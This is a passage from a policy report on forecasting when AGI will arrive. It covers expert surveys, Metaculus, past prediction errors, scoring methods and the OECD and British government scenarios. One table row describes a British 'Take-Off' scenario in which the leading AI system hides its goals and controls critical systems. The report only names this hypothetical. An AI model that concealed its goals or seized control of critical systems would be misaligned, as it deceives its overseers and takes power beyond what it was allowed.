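The experts' answers therefore imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when 0.8 × *G*(*t*) = 0.5, or *G*(*t*) = 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so if the chance rises steadily between those years, the unconditional median is 2057 or 2058. The remaining 20% covers recognition in 2100 or later and no recognition at all.

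This calculation is approximate for a second reason, which is that medians across people do not multiply exactly. Three invented panellists show why:

| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 66.5% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 24% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panellists' own overall chances is 24%. With different individual answers, the product of the medians could be too low instead. The Institute holds every panellist's answers, so it could multiply each person's answers and publish the exact median.

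### Forecasts of what a panel will say

The Institute asks when the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, not when it will arrive, so a panelist who expects AGI in 2045 might answer 2050 if they think their colleagues will take five years to agree.

The Institute once blurred this distinction. In an earlier survey, it asked experts what share of the panel would say that AI in 2030 most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the Institute reported as if it were the probability of the scenario. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, the Institute corrected the wording after criticism, apparently in part from titotal. The two figures can be very different. For example, an expert who is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" assigns zero probability to a majority choosing it.

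The panel's repeated questions are good evidence of changing opinion because the Institute can compare the same people's answers over time, which rules out a change in who answered as the cause. In 2025 and again in 2026, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity, level 9 to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

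In 2026 the experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined 35% on average, while their answers about AGI imply about 20% by 2039. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians. Still, some panellists apparently think AI could change society as much as agriculture did before the panel agrees that AGI exists. A government that asked only about AGI would miss that part of their forecast.

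### Metaculus

Anyone can register a forecast on Metaculus and change it at any time, so its medians are much more current than those of AI Impacts. But its forecasters are self-selected, and those who spend time on questions about AGI may already think it is near.

Metaculus has two questions on when general AI will arrive. In 2020 the median date for the harder one, on the first "general" AI, was about 50 years away. By December 2024 it was 2031. The site's list of questions on 26 July 2026 gave October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. The date for "weakly general" AI was August 2028, based on about 1,800. The expected wait for the first "general" AI was therefore about six years in both late 2024 and mid-2026. If forecasters had thought AI was progressing as they expected, they would have kept the same date, and the wait would have shortened.

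The Metaculus date of 2032 and the Institute's date of 2050 are based on very different definitions of AGI. A system could pass Metaculus's tests years before it met the Institute's standard in every desk job, so the same group of forecasters could consistently believe both dates.

### How to weigh what company leaders say

Leaders of AI companies often give earlier dates. Portfolio notes that the Institute's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. A minister should keep the leaders' statements separate from survey results, because nobody selected the leaders by a known method or asked them all the same question, and few give a probability.

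Some statements are too vague to check. When GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman hinted that it might mark the beginning of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Jack Clark's forecast, a 60% chance of an AI system that could build its own successor by the end of 2028, is far more useful because it gives a date, a probability and a fairly definite event.

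Leaders' inside knowledge of unreleased models and failed experiments is most useful for forecasting the next year or two. It is little help in forecasting 2045, because nobody can tell from a model six months from release whether progress will plateau in the next two decades. Leaders also lose this advantage as soon as the model is on sale and others can test it.

Tech executives also profit when people believe that AGI is near, as the scientists complained about von der Leyen's sources. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, is similarly suspicious of executives' warnings of catastrophe, which she says draw attention away from data centres and AI weapons while the executives get rich.

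Employees have similar conflicts of interest, and some admit it. In autumn 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious because the laboratory pays her. Palisade found the speakers through its own contacts, and mostly those with something to say agreed to take part, so the interviews don't show how common their beliefs are among their colleagues.

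If a company executive says AGI is two years away because of unpublished results, a ministry can ask to see those results or to have an independent evaluator test the model. If the company refuses, the ministry has little more than an interested party's opinion.

### What agreement is worth

When most of a large panel gives AGI a substantial chance of arriving this century, a government can no longer treat the idea as something only a few companies believe. The AI Impacts results are especially useful evidence of this because most respondents probably don't work for the leading laboratories. Grace recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates and doing more dedicated analysis rather than acting on the exact figures.

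Agreement is much weaker evidence that a date is right, because the people on a panel read the same papers and see the same product launches. If they share a mistake, asking more of them will not remove it. For an average of *n* estimates that are each equally uncertain, the equivalent number of independent estimates is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. If ρ were 0.1, the 1,580 researchers of the 2024 survey would be worth about ten independent ones. If it were 0.5, they would be worth two. Nobody knows the real value for forecasts of AGI, but even a modest correlation makes the size of a survey much less impressive.

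A large sample can also give a false impression of consensus. Grace and colleagues explain that the uncertainty band around AI Impacts' average forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people responded, not because their predictions had converged. Many researchers may not realise how far apart they are. When AI Impacts asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% answered "not much".

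The Institute's experts and superforecasters both gave 80%, and their conditional medians were only three years apart. This is stronger evidence than agreement among experts alone, because superforecasters need no career in AI. But both groups had seen the same public evidence, and members of each group can disagree widely even when the groups' medians are close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in the panel's 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%.

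Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the year's AI progress about as well as people who expected it later. Comparing their forecasts for 2025 would therefore not have helped a government choose between the two camps.

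## How past forecasts fared

Scientists have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, so many of their dates have already passed. By 2018, AI Impacts had counted about 1,300 public predictions, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*. Few came with a probability or a clear test. Forecasters have only recently begun to answer precise questions about AI whose answers are later scored, and most of those questions covered only the next few years.

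### Simon, Dartmouth and Dreyfus

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, made two of the best-known early predictions. In a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, he said that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) says the two expected the changes they predicted in about ten years. University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science* notes that they predicted a computer would become world chess champion, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In a sentence that AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* quotes from one of his books, Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years, but by 1985 they could not.

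In a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, four scientists expected ten people to make significant progress in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) argue in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that this would have seemed the most reliable estimate of its day, because the four had relevant experience, divided the problem into parts and foresaw several difficulties. The scientists' mistake was to assume that tasks people find easy, such as understanding a sentence, would also be easy for a machine that could already do hard mathematics.

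The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, did better. In 1965 he correctly predicted that the optimism would fade and that the ambiguity of human language would be a serious obstacle, but he also suggested that digital computers might be close to the limit of what they could do. An official in 1965 would have had good reason to trust the computer scientists over Dreyfus, even though their forecasts turned out to be less accurate.

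Simon's optimism may not have been typical of the field. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* examines six dated public predictions from before 1980, all of which put human-level AI less than 30 years away. But when the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 people in the early 1970s, the median answer was 50 years. His form apparently offered no choice between 20 and 50 years, so the true median may have been lower. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that in later decades, too, surveys gave dates roughly ten years later than public statements by similar people. A possible reason is that people with a striking prediction are more likely to publish it.

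### A spreadsheet error and the "twenty years away" rule

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, drew on a collection of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction gave a range. The two then compared 62 predictions by "experts" with 33 by "non-experts". Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away according to 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones. They concluded that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from the non-experts'.

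That comparison was mistaken, as its authors have since agreed. They had misread a column in the spreadsheet, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and several others were therefore in both groups. The 2014 paper repeats the finding, and people who quote either paper may not know about the error.

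Armstrong later sorted the predictions by the predictors' field. Human-level AI was 10 to 25 years away in 54% of AGI researchers' predictions, 47% of futurists', 27% of other AI researchers' and 13% of everyone else's. The groups are small, but they seem to differ. Most of the predicted dates have yet to arrive, so this doesn't show that any group is more accurate.

Only about a third of the predictions Armstrong and Sotala studied put AI 15 to 25 years away, so the data never quite showed that it is *always* that far off. They also found that 15 predictions whose dates had passed looked much like the rest, and inferred that newer ones probably had the same flaws. AI Impacts objected that predictions which have already failed are not a fair sample of old predictions. Suppose that in 1990 and again in 2000, equal numbers of people said 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2012, two-thirds of the failed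 predictions would be 10-year ones and none would be 30-year ones, even though people made the same predictions in both years.

In AI Impacts' cleaned set of 65 predictions, people writing before and after 2000 expected similar waits for AI. They may have ignored the evidence and picked a number of years that felt comfortable, but an unchanging wait can also be reasonable. Someone who gives AI a 3% chance of arriving in each year, if it has not already arrived, will always have a median forecast about 23 years away.

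Researchers in more recent surveys have not kept repeating the same number of years. The 18-year wait in the latest AI Impacts survey happens to fall within the famous range.

### The Brier score and a mathematics medal

Simon gave a date without a probability, so he could only be right or wrong. To grade a probability, forecasters often use the Brier score:

(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

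The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament provides a real example. Its 169 participants were experts on various global risks and superforecasters, and one question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to this outcome. Treated as a yes-or-no question, it produces these scores:

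| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability they gave | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Brier score, since it happened | 0.955 | 0.835 |
| Brier score if it had not happened | 0.001 | 0.007 |

Both groups did very badly on this question, and the superforecasters did worse. Events with a 2.3% probability should still happen about once in 43 times, though, so this one outcome does not prove that the superforecasters' answer was unreasonable. If both groups gave the same answers to many similar questions, the experts would score better if such events happened more than about 5.5% of the time, halfway between the two groups' probabilities.

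The tournament's forecasters also underestimated AI progress on three tests of language models, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes probabilities of 7% to 20%, and experts gave them 21% to 44%. Across all four AI questions, the averages were 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. Four underestimates are more worrying than one, but they are not independent, because better language models can raise all four results at once.

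The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across the 38 of 172 questions scored so far.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and another that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not beat the trend rule. A ministry that hires a forecaster should therefore check whether the forecaster is more accurate than a simple extension of the recent trend.

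### Too slow on some things, too fast on others

Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before the 2022 tournament too. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which paid forecasters predicted scores on several AI tests. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be about 13% in mid-2022, but it was about 50%.

Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people to a survey that closed early that year:

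| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human experts' level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
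| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Although half of these people expected machines that could do every task by 2030, their forecasts were too high on some questions and too low on others. They overestimated public concern and SWE-bench scores, but underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. They also underestimated Cybench scores. Some did not extend the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores that made their models look dangerous. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

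People have also expected automation too soon, especially of physical work. A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the dates AI experts predicted for various tasks with what happened. AI could write simple Python programs in 2021, five years earlier than the experts predicted. But they had also expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and no robot had done so when the table was published.

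In April 2019 Elon Musk forecast that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla missed that date by years, opening its first small service in June 2025 with its own staff on board to monitor the cars. Waymo, however, began offering the public rides without a driver in Phoenix in October 2020, so a forecast that some company would offer such rides by the end of that year would have been right.

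A government cannot correct such errors by moving every date by the same amount, but it can at least ask for separate forecasts of when AI will pass a test, when a company will sell a product that does the job, and when most employers will use it.

### How fast AI 2027 is coming true

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* includes many figures that readers can check. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland explained that the scenario's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began. Lifland acknowledged that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but thought the detail was worth it.

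*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with the events of 2025. For each numerical prediction, it estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning on schedule. The overall estimate was about 0.65, or roughly two-thirds of the predicted pace.

The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo reasonably did not want it to dominate, so they averaged within each category first and then across categories. Without that step, the mean is 0.75 and the median is 0.84. A development that the scenario places 24 months away would take 37 months at a pace of 0.65 and 29 months at 0.84.

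The scenario's clearest miss was on software repair. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted, while its revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. Progress on the coding time horizon was on schedule, at 1.04 times the predicted pace, when compared with a central path from the group's timelines model, but well behind, at 0.66 times, when compared with a graph that the group had published with an error in it.

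Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace, though these are harder to grade. For example, the scenario described developers as updating their models "frequently", which one reader said could mean every few months or every day. A more definite prediction, that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, looked wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the actual lead among American companies at two months at most.

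Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, which is a reason for caution. Kurzweil's record shows how much the result can depend on who does the grading. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them. The volunteers rated 42% of the statements true or weakly true, even though they counted anything that had happened by 2011. Assessments that Kurzweil commissioned rated 102 of 108 predictions correct, or 127 of 147. Lifland and Kokotajlo, by contrast, published their calculations and reported a result that counts against their scenario.

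Unlike *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's earlier forecast tended to place events too late. In 2021 he described how AI might develop up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, he got nearly everything right. But AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, when he had expected 2025, and the United States limited chip exports to China more than a year before his date. The wave of AI propaganda he expected did not arrive. A reader who concluded from that record that Kokotajlo tends to be too slow would have moved the dates in *AI 2027* earlier, when they needed to be later.

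More of the group's figures can be checked at the end of 2026. By then, the scenario has the leading company earning $55 billion a year and valued at $2.5 trillion, with AI making research on algorithms progress 1.9 times as fast. A central path in the accompanying model has AI completing software tasks that take about three working weeks 80% of the time. Von der Leyen's claim about human reasoning is for the same date, but she gave no comparable figures to check.

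### Why one distant event cannot show calibration

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035. The forecast's Brier score will be 0.36 if AGI arrives by then and 0.16 if it does not. Neither score would show that 40% was the right probability, because testing calibration requires many separate forecasts and the first arrival of AGI is a single event.

If events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen only 60% of the time, it takes about 84 independent questions to distinguish that gap from chance, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. Questions about AI are rarely independent, so in practice it would take more.

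A score based on only a few forecasts can easily mislead. The 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. If OpenAI had left the weapons rating alone, the score would have improved to 0.124. The survey also asked about persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category, so the question could not be scored.

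Forecasters can offer earlier evidence by publishing milestones that ought to precede the distant event. Outsiders can then see a forecast going wrong a year or two before its final date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but criticises the company for leaving out such milestones. The post then defines "powerful AI" more precisely and puts the chance of it by early 2027 at about 6%.

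Milestones help settle a dispute only if the two sides expect different results. Some people expect AGI late because they think test scores will rise slowly. Others expect the scores to rise quickly but think they mean little for real work. Another year of rapid gains on the tests would be evidence against the first view but not the second.

A forecaster's answers should also be consistent with one another. The chance of AGI by 2035 cannot be lower than the chance by 2030, and the chance that AI can do every job cannot be lower than the chance that it can do every job *and* costs less than people. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys failed a check of this kind by putting the automation of all occupations decades after the automation of all tasks. A forecaster who passes such checks can still be wrong.

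Records of past revisions allow a subtler test, because a forecaster should not expect the next revision to raise or lower the forecast on average. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 30% today and sees a 40% chance that news over the next year will raise it to 50%. The other possible outcomes must then lower it to about 17% on average, because 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 17% is about 30%. If the forecaster expects good news to raise the forecast and a lack of news to leave it unchanged, 30% is already too low.

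Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in the spring of 2026, and the AI Futures Project has published a post on how their forecasts changed. Forecasters who respond to evidence can be expected to move their dates in both directions. A date that moved earlier in every update would be more suspicious, because the forecaster should have noticed the pattern and made a larger correction at once.

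### From next year to mid-century

The 2022 tournament gives governments little reason to think that forecasters who are accurate about next year's test scores are also more reliable about 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 scored questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not share a distinctive view of the long-run dangers. These were estimates of risk, not dates for AGI, but forecasts of AGI's arrival pose a similar problem.

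Forecasts generally get less accurate the further ahead they reach. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in a study of political experts that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. In AI, the one-year forecasts for 2025 were much closer to the actual outcomes than the three-year forecasts from the 2022 tournament, but the comparison is rough because the forecasters and the questions were different.

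A Metaculus tournament that began in 2019 could provide a better comparison, because its questions ranged from six months to more than six years ahead. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined the results in June 2023, when 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Long-range questions tend to be answered last, so early scores come mostly from short-range ones.

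A constant bias about the pace of AI progress causes larger errors in longer forecasts. If AI always moves at 65% of the pace a forecaster expects, an event predicted for one year from now arrives about six months late, and one predicted for twenty years from now arrives almost eleven years late. A forecaster with that bias could look quite good on questions about the year ahead.

Long-range questions also depend on a different kind of event than short-range ones. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", which takes money and steady work, and "insight", which takes a new idea. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but mathematicians seldom predict when someone will solve a famous problem, because nobody knows when the right idea will come. Next year's test scores depend mostly on grind. If AGI needs one or two ideas that nobody has had yet, even a perfect record of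 predicting those scores is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive.

Experts also learn best from quick, repeated feedback. A weather forecaster finds out every day whether it rained, but for most people who predict AGI, the outcome comes too late to help them improve.

The 2022 tournament includes one early test of a forecast about AGI itself. Superforecasters gave a 1% probability, and domain experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If he does, both groups will have been badly wrong, the superforecasters more so. Otherwise, the superforecasters will score slightly better, but the result will hardly help anyone choose between the two estimates, since both groups thought it very unlikely that he would.

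## Scenarios without probabilities, and decisions without a date

Some official bodies decline to give a date for AGI because no track record yet shows whose forecast to trust. They describe several possible futures and advise governments to plan for all of them. A ministry with a limited budget still has to choose what to fund, but it can often do so without knowing the date.

### The OECD's four paths to 2030

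Hobbs and colleagues reviewed published research and interviewed nine experts for their February 2026 study. Eight work at universities, one works at Britain's AI Security Institute, and none works for an AI company. The experts included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had already advised the UN Council of Presidents on AGI. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures reviewed the draft scenarios.

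If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They handle short, clearly defined tasks, but people must supply the context and check for invented facts. If progress slows, AI becomes a useful assistant for computer work that takes a person hours or days, but it still learns little on the job. If progress continues, AI completes month-long professional projects that need only a computer, while people set the direction. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals that it can revise, though most robots still lag behind human workers.

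Hobbs and colleagues give a historical parallel for each path. The speed of passenger aircraft rose quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. Discoveries of new antibiotics slowed after the 1960s. The power of computer chips doubled about every two years for five decades, and DNA sequencing got cheaper at an accelerating rate. Technologies have evidently followed all four paths, but four chosen examples don't show how common each path is.

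The scores below use the OECD's five-level indicators, on which 5 is roughly human level.

| Scale | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | AGI variant | Superintelligence variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Above 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | Above 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Above 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Above 5 |
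| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Above 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Above 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Above 5 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The scores for stalled progress are the OECD's ratings for late 2024. Hobbs and colleagues treat them as the level of 2025, so the starting point leaves out a year of progress.

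They call AGI and superintelligence "speculative" variants of the accelerating path, but they conclude that the capabilities in all the scenarios and variants, including superintelligence, are plausible by 2030. AGI in their sense is only one level higher than the main scenario on the two physical scales. A minister might misread "speculative" as meaning that they consider both variants too unlikely to plan for.

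Six less dramatic variants change the mix of abilities. In "Forgetful AI", progress continues but poor memory holds back problem solving and social skills. In "Digital-Only AI", software advances while robots stay at their 2024 level. These variants may be more useful to many ministries than the extreme scenarios, because AI has progressed unevenly.

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios because they consider them too uncertain to estimate accurately. They report that the nine experts' expectations for 2030 matched the slowing and continuing scenarios, though all nine thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some considered superintelligence possible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people even within several decades.

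The interviewers also asked when, if ever, AI would outperform people on most relevant capabilities with little or no human input. The study gives the answers only in general terms. Nine dates would be far too few for a reliable forecast, but they would have shown how many of the experts were doubters. Asking for probabilities was not a new idea to the team, since Rafał Kierzenkowski, who co-wrote the study, had announced the OECD's forecasting exercise in 2024.

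The study is a working paper and, according to a notice at the front, should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its member countries. Readers could easily miss this, because the summary begins by crediting the scenarios to "the OECD". The OECD's website also presents the scenarios as a baseline for analysing future developments.

### Britain's five scenarios

The Government Office for Science, or GO-Science, advises British ministers and officials. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which came out in June, has five scenarios on three paths of AI capability:

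| Scenario | AI compared with people by 2030 | Other developments |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption, small economic gains, few job losses |
| Open Frontier | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best; attackers benefit more than defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Economic boom, stable unemployment, people still involved in most tasks |
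| Transformation Economy | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Companies replace many office workers, only half of whom find new jobs |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Arms race; the leading system hides its goals and controls critical systems |

GO-Science built its scenarios from six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. The OECD's scenarios mostly describe the technology, whereas GO-Science also describes the society around it. Two of the GO-Science scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, have equally capable AI, but unemployment stays stable in one and rises to recession levels in the other. How employers use AI may therefore matter as much to a labour ministry as the year it reaches a given level of capability.

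GO-Science says that judging the likelihood of each scenario is outside the scope of its work. Yet it has ruled out one of the OECD's four paths, the one in which progress stalls. Even the lowest capability score in GO-Science's scenarios requires systems substantially better than those of 2026, and one of its key findings is that capabilities "will continue to increase". Some evidence supports this, since AI has already passed the level at which Hobbs and colleagues' stalled scenario ends. But progress could still stop later, and a department that tests a plan for a new data centre against all five British scenarios will not have tested it against a plateau.

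GO-Science also advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on AGI, because the term has no agreed definition and AI could transform society before AGI arrives. Its glossary defines AGI as human-level or better performance across most cognitive tasks. By that definition, three of the five scenarios include AGI by 2030, so officials who use those three are planning for AGI even though GO-Science doesn't label the scenarios that way.

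The previous edition, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), deliberately left out any largely favourable future, so that officials would have problems to solve. GO-Science had worked on it quickly to inform the Bletchley Park summit of 2023, and the government published it only in April 2025. The 2026 edition adds the Augmented Growth scenario to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. It also separates job losses from AI adoption, because a company can use AI widely without dismissing anyone.

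Counting scenarios doesn't show how likely they are, because GO-Science didn't choose its original five by likelihood. The team gave each of five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for a final five that were diverse and interesting.

The earlier edition also provides a rough test of whether experts can judge what is plausible. GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts in 2023. The least capable systems in its range for 2030 were limited to "call and response" under human supervision. By June 2026, GO-Science was describing systems that already operated with high autonomy. Capabilities had passed the bottom of the range four years before 2030, so a set of scenarios can miss the real future even when many experts have helped to write it.

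The OECD and British scenarios should not count as independent support for each other, because Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD study, was also one of the outside experts who reviewed or advised on the British one.

### The climate dispute of 2001

Climate scientists have argued over whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the UN's climate panel published a set of scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions without indicating which were more likely. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that governments need to know how likely warming is before they can respond to it. He argued that if experts don't provide probabilities, readers will supply their own, even though most of them know less.

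Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all potential outcomes and not guess which is most likely. Both had helped write the emissions scenarios. Their position is supported by the danger that an expert's guess can look like knowledge once it has a number.

Schneider's concern about readers soon proved justified. That same July, climate modellers who needed probabilities for a projection of warming assumed that 35 of the emissions scenarios were equally likely. Equal weighting makes the probabilities depend on how the future was divided into scenarios, even though it seems neutral. In GO-Science's set, it would give slow progress a 40% chance, because two of the five scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, have it. If GO-Science had merged those two, the chance would have dropped to 25% without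 any new evidence about AI.

Britain's health department also supplied its own weights, by leaving some scenarios out. When it adapted the 2026 scenarios for health and social care, it assumed high AI capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. In GO-Science's account, the department's strategic question was how the country would use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. That is reasonable for finding out where a health service might fail under pressure. But if the department used the same three scenarios to judge an investment that pays off only if AI becomes very capable, it would in effect assign slow progress a probability of zero.

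The future depends partly on what governments choose to do, which is a stronger argument for Grubler and Nakicenovic's side than false precision. GO-Science leaves all new British policy out of its scenarios so that departments can test their own ideas against the scenarios. In its earlier edition, GO-Science called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. A probability for a complete scenario would therefore be the probability of a world that GO-Science did not expect.

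This objection is weaker for the three capability paths, because British policy has little influence on how fast American and Chinese companies improve their models. Experts could put probabilities on those paths but not on the stories about jobs and diplomacy. Publishing every expert's number would help keep readers from mistaking a guess for knowledge, and the UN's scientific panel could do the same.

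GO-Science rejects this approach in principle. It distinguishes uncertainty from risk, and holds that more data or calculated probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty. It is right that no calculation will reveal the date of AGI, but a finance ministry that refuses to fund a precaution has judged, at least implicitly, that the danger is too unlikely or too small to justify the cost. Others can challenge that judgement if officials write it down. Schneider continued to work with probabilities, and *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways* (Schneider and Mastrandrea, 2005) used them to assess which emissions would lead to dangerous warming.

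### How likely is likely enough

A government often needs only to know whether the probability of AGI is above or below a certain level. Suppose it can prepare now at a cost *C*. If it doesn't, the same protection will be ready only at some later date, and if AGI arrives before then, the country suffers a loss *L* that early preparation would have averted. If *p* is the chance of this happening, waiting costs *p* × *L* on average. Preparing now is worth it when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or

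*p* > *C* / *L*

The median date of AGI does not appear in this rule. Only the probability of arrival before the protection would otherwise be ready matters.

Suppose a country could train a team to respond to AI emergencies within a few months, but would otherwise not have one until the end of 2033. The loss it would avert is €10 billion. One forecaster has a median of 2040 and gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving before the end of 2033. Another has a median of 2060 and gives it 6%. (All these numbers are invented.)

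| Cost of preparing now | *C* / *L* | Forecaster with median 2040 | Forecaster with median 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | 2% | Prepare | Prepare |
| €1 billion | 10% | Prepare | Wait |
| €2 billion | 20% | Wait | Wait |

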